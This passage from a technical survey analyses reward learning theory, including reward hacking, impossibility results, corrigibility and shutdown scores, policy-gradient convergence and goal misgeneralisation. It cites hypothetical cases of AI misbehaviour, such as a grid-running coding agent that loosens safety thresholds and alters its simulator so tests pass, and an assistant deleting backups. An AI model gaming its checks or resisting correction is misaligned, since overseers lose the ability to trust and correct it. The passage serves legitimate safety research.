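| | True reward | Learned reward | Share of steps if always moving | Share of steps if staying at the means |
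|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 83.3% | 0% |
| Means | −1 | 7.5 | 8.3% | 100% |
| End | 10 | 9.25 | 8.3% | 0% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.75 | −1 |
| Average learned reward | | | 1.40 | 7.5 |

The best policy for the learned reward goes to the means and stays there. It earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can have in this environment. The same happens for every ε between 0 and 1 if M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is 1.12 here.

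The best policy can stay at the means even when the learned reward only partly confuses the value with the true reward. Suppose the learned reward gives weight w to the value and 1 − w to the true reward. With ε = 0.1 and M = 10, the best policy for this learned reward stays at the means once w exceeds about 0.22. With ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000, a weight of about 0.011 is enough. Under the paper's general theorem, any fixed weight above 0 leads to the worst outcome if ε is small enough and M is large enough.

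None of the remedies above would prevent this. The data are already unlimited and reach every state, and the choices already follow a logistic formula. Pessimism protects against uncertainty about the fitted reward, but here there is none. The bounds of Zhu and colleagues and of Kang assume that people choose by the true reward alone. With these labels, the bounds would only guarantee fast convergence to the wrong policy.

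Marklund and colleagues prove the result for this one environment and expect it to hold wherever high rewards are hard to collect often and some state with a low reward but a high value is easy to revisit. They point to earlier experiments with the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to pass a ladder to reach a key. The trained system stayed on the ladder's top rung indefinitely because the learned reward gave it points for being close to success. They caution that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value.

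The outcome depends on precisely how people take the future into account. They might judge a step by how far it falls short of the best available action. The learned reward for a step would then be

r − 0.75 + (value of the next state) − (value of the present state),

which is potential shaping with the value as the potential. Staying at the means would earn −1.75 per step and moving would earn 0, so the right policy would win. Marklund and colleagues note, however, that earlier experiments with learned approximations of this quantity produced poor policies.

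### Repairing a flawed reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repair a hand-written proxy reward by adding a learned correction. Their guarantee that the final policy is at least as good as the reference policy assumes the error-free labels just described, where people prefer the run with lower regret. A run's regret is the total amount by which its steps fall short of the best action.

This works because the trained policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so its runs have no regret under that reward, and no run of the reference policy ranks above them. Once the policy has stopped changing, people have compared each of its possible runs with each possible run of the reference policy, and the repaired reward matches all their choices. So people never preferred a reference run. Every run of the trained policy therefore has a true regret no higher than that of any reference run, and its average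 true regret is no higher than the reference policy's. The argument also requires a finite set of runs and a policy that is exactly optimal for the repaired reward.

A variant of the method also has a bound on total regret. It tracks every policy that could still be best given the data. By default, it asks people to compare runs of the current policy with runs of the reference policy. If another pair of candidate policies is more informative by over a set factor, or if either default policy can no longer be the best, it asks about the most informative pair instead. Over T rounds, total regret grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the bound on average regret per round falls to about a tenth when T grows a hundredfold. The constant in the bound increases with the number of features, the set factor, and the flatness of the logistic function at large differences. If the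 transition probabilities are unknown, it also increases with the numbers of states and actions and the length of a run.

This second theorem assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features with known size limits. It also assumes a different kind of label, in which people compare runs by return and make errors according to the Bradley–Terry model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used labels of this kind in their experiments but left out the search for the most informative pair, which is intractable in large environments. They acknowledge that the regret bound therefore does not apply to the version they tested.

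The tested version works partly because of two terms in its training objective that neither theorem covers. The first discourages any correction to a pair of runs that the proxy already ranks correctly. The second applies to pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly, and favours lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one, since hand-written rewards more often overrate bad behaviour than underrate good behaviour. Without these two terms, the repaired rewards produced worse and less stable policies in all four test environments.

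## General impossibility results and the targets that escape them

The theorems so far concern particular methods, such as a stopping rule or a penalty, but three papers from 2026 claim limits on much broader classes of methods. Such a limit matters more if every method fails on all problems in a class than if each method fails on at least one. For example, no program can shorten every file without losing information, yet compression works well on ordinary documents because they have regularities that the hard cases lack.

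### Agreement as a communication problem

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as reaching agreement by exchanging messages. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M tasks. Each task has a set of up to D possible states and an objective f that gives each state a score from 0 to 1. For example, the states might be conversations, and f might score how harmless each one is. Each agent starts with its own prior probabilities for the states and partial information about which state is the actual one. The agents send each other messages, such as their current estimates of the expected score, and rule out states that don't fit what they hear. They have agreed when, for every task and every pair of agents, their expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

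The main lower bound holds even for honest, perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. For some objectives, states and priors, every way of communicating takes at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε) bits.

The N² arises because every pair has to agree, including pairs of AI systems. The factor M means that in the hard cases, agreement on one task doesn't make agreement on the others easier.

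Nayebi calls this a "No-Free-Lunch" principle and concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. The formula supports that conclusion only if the number of values is astronomically large. With 1,000 values, 10 agents and ε = 0.01, it gives about 660,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes, ignoring the constant in front. The number of bits becomes prohibitive if M is comparable to D, so that nearly every state needs its own value. But someone who values honesty values it in conversations on many topics, so that one value covers a great many states.

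Another lower bound depends on the number of states, D, and applies to agents who first construct a common prior and then use it to agree. If each bit they send shifts the evidence by at most a constant factor, they need on the order of M · N² · (D·ν + log(1/ε)) bits in the worst case, where ν is the distance between their priors. This bound can be enormous. If the states are texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, for example, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ of them.

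The dependence on D disappears if the agents share a prior from the start. Scott Aaronson proved that two such agents need only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are, as Nayebi (2025) notes in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper. With ε and δ at 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages. Real cases resemble the hard ones only if a person's expectations and a model's differ separately in many states. This is doubtful, since a language model learns its expectations largely from human writing, but someone would have to measure how far the two differ.

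Nayebi anticipates the objection that neither people nor AI systems are ideal reasoners, and replies that if agreement is hard for ideal agents, it is harder for weaker ones. This is a fair answer for the hard cases, but it doesn't show that ordinary cases are hard. Agreement is also weaker than alignment, because a system may share a person's estimate of how harmful an action would be and take the action anyway.

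### Rare states and finite samples

Nayebi also concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when there are many states and few samples, because the samples cover too few of the rare states with high losses. Suppose one conversation in a million puts an assistant in a position to delete a company's backups. Deleting them loses 1,000 points, and ordinary conversations score between 0 and 1. If the developer samples 100,000 conversations, there is a 90% chance that this situation never appears, in which case the reward model's score for deleting the backups is a guess. A 95% chance of seeing the situation takes about 3 million samples.

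The agreement criterion can miss this problem too. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 squeezes the whole ordinary range into a thousandth of the scale, so ε = 0.01 permits a difference of 10 points. The possible loss of the backups changes the average score of a conversation by only 0.001 points, so two agents could agree within ε even if one of them ignores the loss completely. To prevent that, somebody has to make the backups a separate task.

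Poor coverage leads to reward hacking only if the reward model also overrates the harmful action and training makes that action more common. Penalties that keep a policy close to a reference policy limit how much more common the action can become.

The formal result behind the claim is about agents with limited computing power who learn about each other's priors by sampling. For any protocol of a certain kind, there is a task and a pair of priors at distance ν that require on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message. Nayebi sets ν to about e⁻ᴰ, which makes the number of samples exponential in D. But priors this close are almost identical. With only 100 states, the agents' initial expected scores would differ by less than 10⁻⁴³. The samples are needed to detect a difference far too small to matter for any practical ε.

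The paper also gives an upper bound of about 10 to the power 10¹³ steps for one algorithm to bring two agents of this kind to a loose agreement on one task. A faster algorithm may exist.

Nayebi's practical advice, to concentrate oversight on the states that matter most for safety, is sounder than the word "inevitable" suggests. If testers put the backup situation into one test conversation in ten, they need only 29 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it, but they have to know beforehand that backups are a danger.

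### Reward hacking as moral hazard

Economists use the term moral hazard for situations where an employer cannot observe everything an employee does. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift their effort towards those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI systems.

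An output has N qualities, and the evaluation condenses them into K numbers, with K smaller than N. The system has a fixed budget of effort to divide among the qualities, with diminishing returns on each. People value quality i with weight wᵢ. The system behaves as if the weights were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured quality, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one,

where rᵢ is the weight that the evaluation gives to the quality. The number λ, between 0 and 1, expresses how far the evaluation drives behaviour, as opposed to people's actual values. The main theorem is that unmeasured qualities receive less effort than they should, so the output is worth less than it could be.

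Suppose, for example, that an evaluation measures polish but not accuracy, while people value both equally. Each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, the budget is 100, and all the weights wᵢ and rᵢ are 1.

| λ | Effort on polish | Effort on accuracy | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ideal) | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 45 | 14.12 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.42 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.95 |

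The distortion is inevitable in this model, but at λ = 0.1 it reduces the value by about 0.1%. The theorem sets no minimum on the loss.

Wang and Huang put no restriction on how the evaluation turns N qualities into K numbers. Suppose it reports a single number, polish plus accuracy. Then K is 1 and N is 2, so their axiom holds, but a system that maximises this number divides its effort equally and loses nothing. An evaluation can therefore have fewer dimensions than the true objective without causing distortion. Their result comes from their formula for the weights, which assumes that the evaluation scores some qualities separately and ignores the rest. Given this assumption, distortion follows almost immediately, because raising the relative weight of some qualities under a fixed budget draws effort away from the others.

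Whether a given reward model ignores something people care about is an empirical question. Even if it does, effort on a measured quality may also improve an unmeasured one. For example, checking sources for a citation can also catch errors. The theoretical model rules this out by assuming that each quality depends only on the effort spent on it.

The paper's more practical proposal is a distortion index, the ratio of the system's weight to people's weight for each quality. Developers could estimate it before deployment from the gradients of the reward model and from surveys of what users value. An index is informative only in comparison with the others, so Wang and Huang's statement that a measured quality with an index above 1 gets too much effort can be false. If three equally valuable qualities have indices of 1.1, 2 and 0.5 and the same square-root returns to effort, the first gets 22%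 of the effort when it should get a third, because the second gets so much.

They also argue that tools make reward hacking worse without limit. The number of pairs of tools grows with the square of the number of tools, and each interacting pair adds a quality to check. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. However, the damage depends on how much the uncovered qualities are worth, and the main theorem does not show that the damage grows with the share left uncovered. A test of the final result, such as whether a customer received the right refund, can also check many interactions at once.

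### Maximising outcomes with too little information

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study how much information about people's preferences a consequentialist proxy must contain before a very capable system can maximise it safely. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of how they came about, and deontological if it scores actions directly, for example by how closely they imitate a person's.

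The system in their model knows its environment perfectly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Two reference values define catastrophe:

- The contemporary value V₀ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or people's preferences. A robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
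- The primordial value V̄ is the best expected true reward from maximising a reward function chosen without such information. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it.

The paper assumes that V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is well above it. Performance is catastrophic if the expected true reward falls below a threshold V†, which may lie anywhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the system maximises the best such uninformed reward function.

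The main theorem says that to stay at or above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) · KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

bits of information about the true reward. The KL divergence compares two biased coins with these probabilities of heads. The number p is the probability, averaged over environments, that a capable system can bring about a given outcome, for whichever outcome is easiest. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will turn out to be possible. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, the proxy needs enough information for about a million contingencies.

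With V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01, the KL factor is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is quite feasible. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a coding agent might need millions or billions of terabytes. To reach a billion terabytes with the same p, the KL factor would have to be around a terabyte. At V† = 0.5, this requires V̄ + σ̄/2 to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

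This theorem is an average-case result over possible preferences, and it depends mostly on their assumed distribution. The true rewards of any two outcomes are independent, so the reward of a future that differs from a good one by a single comma in a log file is as uncertain as any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes, where outcomes in the same group share a reward and different groups have independent rewards. They argue that p can stay just as small if the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. But if one group is as broad as "the power stays on", and a capable system can almost always bring it about, p is close to 1 and the bound in the example drops to about 2.3 bits.

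The theorem also requires that the proxy contain no information about the environment beyond what the true reward provides. Human feedback usually contains such information, because people judge answers using what they know about the world.

The paper describes a coding agent that runs an energy grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Marklund and colleagues accept that developers could correct the proxy to rule out this behaviour once somebody had identified it, but they think there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

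The paper's other main result, Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited capability. The system now maximises λ times the proxy reward minus the KL divergence from a random choice among the best uninformed policies. This is the RLHF objective with β = 1/λ, applied to whole policies. For any positive amount of information, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a value of λ for which the expected true reward exceeds V₀. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem proves that such a pair exists, but it doesn't show which λ to use with a particular proxy or how large the gain would be. The paper also mentions learning preferences during deployment, which might reduce the risk without restricting capability.

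Because V† can be as high as V₀, even a small shortfall may count as catastrophic. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead defines degrees of catastrophe, using two reference values. The baseline value is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the expected return of a sequence of states unrelated to people's preferences. Formally, the sequence is drawn from the distribution with the shortest computer description among those independent of the true reward. The degree of catastrophe is how far performance falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value, or roughly how much of the benefit of past human activity the agent undoes. If the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, a robot that knocks over a vase might have a performance of 99.9, and one that wrecks the power supply might have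 a performance of 20.

Unlike regret, this scale distinguishes harm from underperformance. Without the sweeping robot, the room stays dirty and the baseline is 0. The robot that lets the room get dirty again has a regret of 2.37, but its value is 2.63, so people are still better off than with no robot. An agent that can change nothing scores exactly the baseline, so it is never catastrophic. The definition alone doesn't determine how much capability a developer can safely add.

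### A small target: corrigibility

These results do not rule out modest targets. Agreement is easy to reach when there are few values, and the catastrophe theorem applies only to objectives that score outcomes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes corrigibility, meaning that a system accepts correction and shutdown. The paper takes five requirements from Nate Soares and colleagues (2015): the system must shut down when asked, not prevent its shutdown, not cause its own shutdown, pass these rules on to any systems it creates, and otherwise pursue its task.

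In the basic version, an assistant with partial information sends a message and then either acts at once, asks for approval and waits, or shuts itself off. If it waits, a human lets it proceed or switches it off. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five scores. The weights below are an example, with the task score kept between −1 and 1.

| Score | What it rewards | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
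| Deference | Waiting for approval | −1 or 1 | 20 |
| Switch access | Not changing the chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 | 12 |
| Truthfulness | Making only true statements | −1 or 1 | 11 |
| Low impact | Leaving a set of other goals unaffected | −1 to 0 | 10 |
| Task | Being useful | −1 to 1 | 1 |

An assistant that acts without asking loses 2 × 20 = 40 points for deference. It can gain at most 22 for truthfulness, 10 for low impact and 2 for the task, a total of 34, so waiting is always better by at least 6 points. Similar margins keep the task score from outweighing the other safety scores. Nayebi proves that with large enough gaps between the weights, every optimal policy waits, tells the truth, leaves the switch alone and has no impact on the other goals, and only then maximises usefulness. This holds whatever the human knows and however rational the human is. But zero impact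 requires an option that affects none of the other goals, and an approved task that changes the world may not have one.

Nayebi also proves that no single reward can meet all five requirements in every environment of a certain class. In this class, one action permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any genuine reward, and some disasters earn positive reward. The positive theorem's setting has no such action. The important difference is that its deference score rewards the act of waiting itself, which makes the objective partly deontological and also places it outside the catastrophe theorem. Keeping five separate scores does not explain how the theorem avoids the impossibility, because its weighted sum is also a single number.

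A corrigible assistant is not necessarily beneficial, because a careless human may approve harmful actions. The guarantee of non-negative expected benefit assumes that the human switches the assistant off whenever acting would be worse in expectation than shutting down, given what the human knows. It also assumes that shutting down has non-negative value on average.

Other researchers have proposed different small targets. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, had already described a safety layer for agents that maximise a utility function and proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". Nayebi's result is therefore novel more for its treatment of partial information and learned scores than for proving corrigibility. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses giving a system the primary goal of being turned off. This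 would remove its reason to resist shutdown but conflicts with the requirement that it not seek its own shutdown.

### What the corrigibility guarantee assumes about learning and planning

In practice, a developer would have to learn the five scores, and the trained policy would not be exactly optimal. For a single step, Nayebi bounds the probability that the assistant acts without approval, shuts itself off, lies or has an unwanted impact by

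C · (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model).

The planning error ε_ctrl is how far the policy's expected score falls short of the best possible. The model error ε_model is the largest error in the learned total score. C is the sum of the reciprocals of the three margins. In the example, the margin for waiting is 6 and the margin for telling the truth is 10. If every impact that counts incurs at least half the maximum penalty, the margin for low impact is 3, and C is 0.6. With both errors at 0.01, the failure probability is at most 3%.

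The total score in this example has a range of 86 points, so an error of 0.01 is very small. If the largest model error reaches 0.42, about half a percent of the range, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The paper's abstract describes learning each score to a mean-squared error of ε, but the theorem's limit on the error applies to every possible history, including situations the data never covered, such as the one with the backups.

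Nayebi extends the result to T steps with a discount factor γ, where the conditions are much harder to meet. Each margin must exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by the task score's limit. The margin for low impact is less than the weight on the low-impact score, and the required gaps make S more than 4.5 times that weight. γ must therefore be below 0.1 whatever weights the designer chooses, so a reward one step ahead counts for less than a tenth of an immediate one. Enlarging the gaps when γ is close to 1, as Nayebi suggests, cannot satisfy the condition because it also increases S.

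The bound on the failure probability also grows exponentially with the number of steps, as γ⁻ᵀ. A failure at a late step barely affects the discounted score, so a nearly optimal policy can still fail often there. With the example weights, γ must be below about 0.027. If γ is 0.02 and there are five steps, the combined error must be below one billionth to keep the failure probability under 1%.

Two further guarantees for many steps are weaker still. The first concerns a meter between 0 and 1 that tracks gradual loss of human control. If no failure occurs, the chance that the meter ever exceeds a level x in T steps is at most exp(−x²/2T), which is 96% for a level of 0.9 and ten steps. The second guarantees that people benefit overall, but only if the expected usefulness in every safe situation is at least the maximum possible usefulness. Expected usefulness cannot exceed the maximum, so the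 two must be equal, and the formula for the permitted error then gives zero.

The proof assumes some of the requirements. Every system the assistant creates inherits the five scores because the theorem defines creation that way. Nayebi separately proves that no program could check this kind of safety for every agent an attacker might have altered. The theorem also takes the planning error as given. This error depends on the policy that training finds, and the theorem does not limit how far that policy falls short of the optimum.

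## From the best policy to the network that training produces

Most theorems about rewards concern the best policy or one given by a formula. Like Nayebi's, they don't establish how close training comes to that policy. Developers adjust the weights of a large network in small steps and keep a network that scores well on the training prompts. Its score may be far below the best possible. Even if its score is close to the best, other networks with the same training score may behave quite differently on other prompts.

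### What policy gradient provably finds

Policy gradient methods repeatedly move a policy's parameters a small step in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. The theory is most complete for tabular policies, which have a separate adjustable number θ(s, a) for every action in every state. Under the softmax rule, the probability of an action is proportional to exp θ(s, a). *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* gives the slope of the value with respect to θ(s, a):

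d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a) / (1 − γ).

Here d(s) is the share of the policy's discounted visits that fall in state s. The advantage A(s, a) is the gain in return from taking action a once instead of following the policy. The convergence proof requires that training can start in any state, because the slope is zero for any state the policy never visits. Cen and Chi also limit the step size to (1 − γ)³/8, which is 0.000125 when γ is 0.9.

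The factor π(a|s) explains why convergence can be so slow. Suppose a single decision earns a reward of 1 for the good answer and 0 for the bad one. If the policy gives the good answer with probability p, the slope is p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is tiny. With infinitely small steps, raising p to 50% takes about 7 units of time from a start of 10%, about 500 from 0.1%, and about 500,000 from one in a million. Cen and Chi likewise explain the exponentially slow cases by the lack of progress when the best action's probability is close to zero.

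One remedy is a penalty that keeps every action's probability away from zero. With it, the number of updates needed to bring the regret down to ε is at most of the order of

|S|²|A|² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²),

times a factor of at least 1 that grows if training rarely starts in the states that matter to the best policy. For 20 states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 160 billion updates.

A neural network uses shared weights to compute the probabilities of all its answers, so a training step that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. The network may also be unable to represent the best policy. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) addresses a simpler case, in which the policy applies the softmax rule to weighted sums of fixed features. States and actions may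 be continuous. The paper proves that if the objective includes a bonus for randomness, the shortfall from its maximum shrinks at least as fast as e^(−Ct), where t is training time and C is a positive constant. The proof assumes infinitely small steps and action values that are weighted sums of the same features, up to a term that depends only on the state. The theorem does not cover deep networks, because their features change during training.

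Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the known remedies for slow convergence also scale badly. One remedy, natural policy gradient, requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which means about 8 × 10¹⁸ entries for a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Another, adding a bonus for randomness, often makes no noticeable difference to language models because there are so many possible outputs.

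### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Razin and colleagues asked which properties of a reward model determine how fast policy gradient makes progress. For a tabular policy and a single prompt, the slope for answer y is π(y) · (r(y) − r̄), where r̄ is the policy's average reward. Probabilities are at most 1, so

Σ π(y)² (r(y) − r̄)² ≤ Σ π(y) (r(y) − r̄)².

The left side is the squared length of the gradient. The right side is the reward variance, which measures how much the reward model's scores vary across the answers the policy is likely to give. If those scores are nearly equal, training barely changes the policy, even if the scores rank the answers correctly.

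Suppose a policy gives three answers equally often.

| | Good answer | Middling answer | Bad answer | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Model P | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| Model Q | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |

Model P ranks everything correctly and model Q does not, but the true reward rises 50 times as fast with Q at the start of training.

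The main theorem applies to language models in general as well as to tabular policies. Let V be the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. The expected reward on any prompt takes time at least of order V^(−1/3) to rise by a fixed amount, so a thousandfold drop in V raises this minimum tenfold. Razin and colleagues prove this by showing that the gradient is small at the start and that the higher derivatives are small too, which prevents the gradient from growing quickly. The constant in this bound depends on the length of the answers, the KL penalty and the network's sensitivity to its weights. The theorem holds for any reward function, including one that counts harmful answers, so low reward variance also delays an increase in harmful answers.

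A second theorem shows that, for any initial tabular policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which the true reward takes arbitrarily long to rise. There is also a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one good answer much higher than the rest. With that model, the true reward rises in time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the initial probability of the good answer. A third theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the initial policy, because each model may separate only answers that one of the policies hardly ever gives.

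Multiplying all the scores by a large number would fix this if the gradient were exact. But developers estimate the gradient from sampled answers, so multiplying the scores also multiplies the sampling noise. In preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the pattern.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the true reward. Five proxies were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. These proxies correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers, and their reward variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. A sixth proxy ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11, and training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training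 on a proxy worked better than training on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26. With longer training, the gains from a proxy levelled off sooner than those from the true reward and could reverse.

After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. These figures come from only six proxies, one of them built to combine high accuracy with low variance, so they don't show how often the problem arises in practice. The team also paired language models of up to 3 billion parameters with public reward models of up to 8 billion. The best reward model differed from one language model to another. The reward model with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

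### Goals that training cannot tell apart

A policy can also score nearly perfectly on a correct reward during training and still fail in new situations. In goal misgeneralisation, the policy remains capable in those situations but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one that training rewarded. This proxy goal is a reward function that favours the same behaviour in nearly all training situations. It differs from a proxy reward in that the policy is not trained on it.

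In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use mazes in which a mouse searches for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. In a minimal version, the mouse makes one move, into either the corner or an alcove, and earns a reward of 1 if it finds the cheese. The cheese is in the alcove in 1% of training mazes and 90% of deployment mazes.

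| Policy | Cheese in corner | Cheese in alcove | Training average | Deployment average | Largest regret in any maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 |

The reward is correct in every maze, but a developer who accepts any policy whose training average is within 0.01 of the best may get the second policy.

The general theorem assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. It also assumes that a policy optimal for the proxy goal can lose more than C on the true goal in a share α of training situations and a share β of deployment situations, and that everywhere else every such policy is also optimal for the true goal. If training finds only some policy whose average return is within ε of the best, and α ≤ ε, then that policy may be optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and fall short on the true goal by more than βC.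 This is possible because a policy that pursues the proxy goal in training loses at most 1 in a share α of situations and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is at most ε. The bound on regret under changed starting states that Cen and Chi describe leads to the same conclusion. Alcove mazes are 90 times as frequent in deployment as in training, and 90 × 0.01 is 0.9, which equals the corner policy's loss.

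Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training a policy to minimise its largest regret, using an adversary that chooses the situations where its regret is largest. They prove that any policy within ε of the minimum has a regret of at most ε in deployment, whatever the mix of situations. The minimum is 0 because a policy that can see which maze it is in could act optimally in each. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every maze, and so on average over any mixture of mazes. The corner policy does not meet this condition because an adversary would always put the cheese in the alcove.

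Most of the difficulty is in meeting the theorem's assumptions. The adversary must be able to construct every kind of situation that will arise in deployment, and the reward must be correct in all of them. If the reward model is learned, the adversary might put the policy in exactly the situations where the reward is wrong. The theorem also assumes that training gets within ε of the minimum, which no result about deep networks guarantees.

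The experiments used three grid worlds and varied the share of training levels that separate the two goals. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced goal misgeneralisation in two of the worlds until about 10% of levels separated the goals. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent it. The adversarial methods keep a collection of levels with high estimated regret, and the more advanced one also edits these levels to make similar ones. In the cheese-in-the-corner world, all the adversarial methods prevented misgeneralisation when 1% of levels separated the goals. When given the exact best return for each level, the more advanced method remained robust in all three worlds down to the smallest positive share tested, one level in 100,000.

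When the best attainable return on a level was not known exactly, the methods estimated it as the highest return seen so far. This estimate failed in a world where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training levels usually had few keys and many chests, and the policy learned to collect more keys than it needed. On levels with many keys and few chests, it rarely achieved a high return even by chance, so the estimated regret was too low and the adversary chose those levels too rarely. The more advanced method then did worse than ordinary training. If no training level separates the goals, these methods can help only by editing levels to create ones that do.

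### What a generalisation bound certifies

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a trained network does on new data than on its training data. For a single policy chosen in advance, it follows from Hoeffding's inequality. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the chance that the average over m independent prompts understates the true average by more than t is at most exp(−2mt²). But training picks the policy after seeing the prompts, so the statement has to hold for all candidate policies at once. To arrange this, fix a prior before training that gives each candidate h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then allow each candidate a failure probability of δ · P(h), so that the total is at most δ. Setting exp(−2mt²) equal to δ · P(h) and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

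true average loss ≤ training average + √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2m).

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this idea to networks drawn at random from a distribution. A compression bound uses a prior that roughly halves a network's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. For example, with 456,285 training prompts and δ = 0.05, the bound adds about 0.07 to the loss for a change to a known base model that fits into 6,400 bits. If the change took 16 bits for each of 4 billion weights, the bound would add about 220, which makes it vacuous because no loss can exceed 1. Researchers call any bound vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing.

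For years, bounds for large networks were vacuous. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound in 2017 by choosing a distribution over networks that minimised it. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used compression to obtain bounds for image recognition at a practical scale, though they were "far from tight". *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, but they required such severe compression that the models wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues then counted individual tokens instead of documents as data in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024). This gave non-vacuous bounds for a model with 70 billion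 parameters, compressed only by storing its weights with less precision.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, sharpened the token-level bounds. In their typical example, the training loss is about 2 nats per token and the bound adds about 1.8, for a total of about 3.8. Random guessing among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 11. A loss of 2 is equivalent to guessing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to guessing among about 45. Their bounds tighten as models grow. However, Lotfi and colleagues explain that token-level bounds of this kind cover new continuations of the contexts in the training data, not new contexts. The bounds also apply only to text prediction, before any reward training.

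In reward training, the steps of a run depend on one another, so the standard proof does not apply. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a measure of how quickly the dependence fades, and obtains non-vacuous bounds on simulated control tasks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives the first such bounds for a reward-trained language model with billions of parameters. The model's rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

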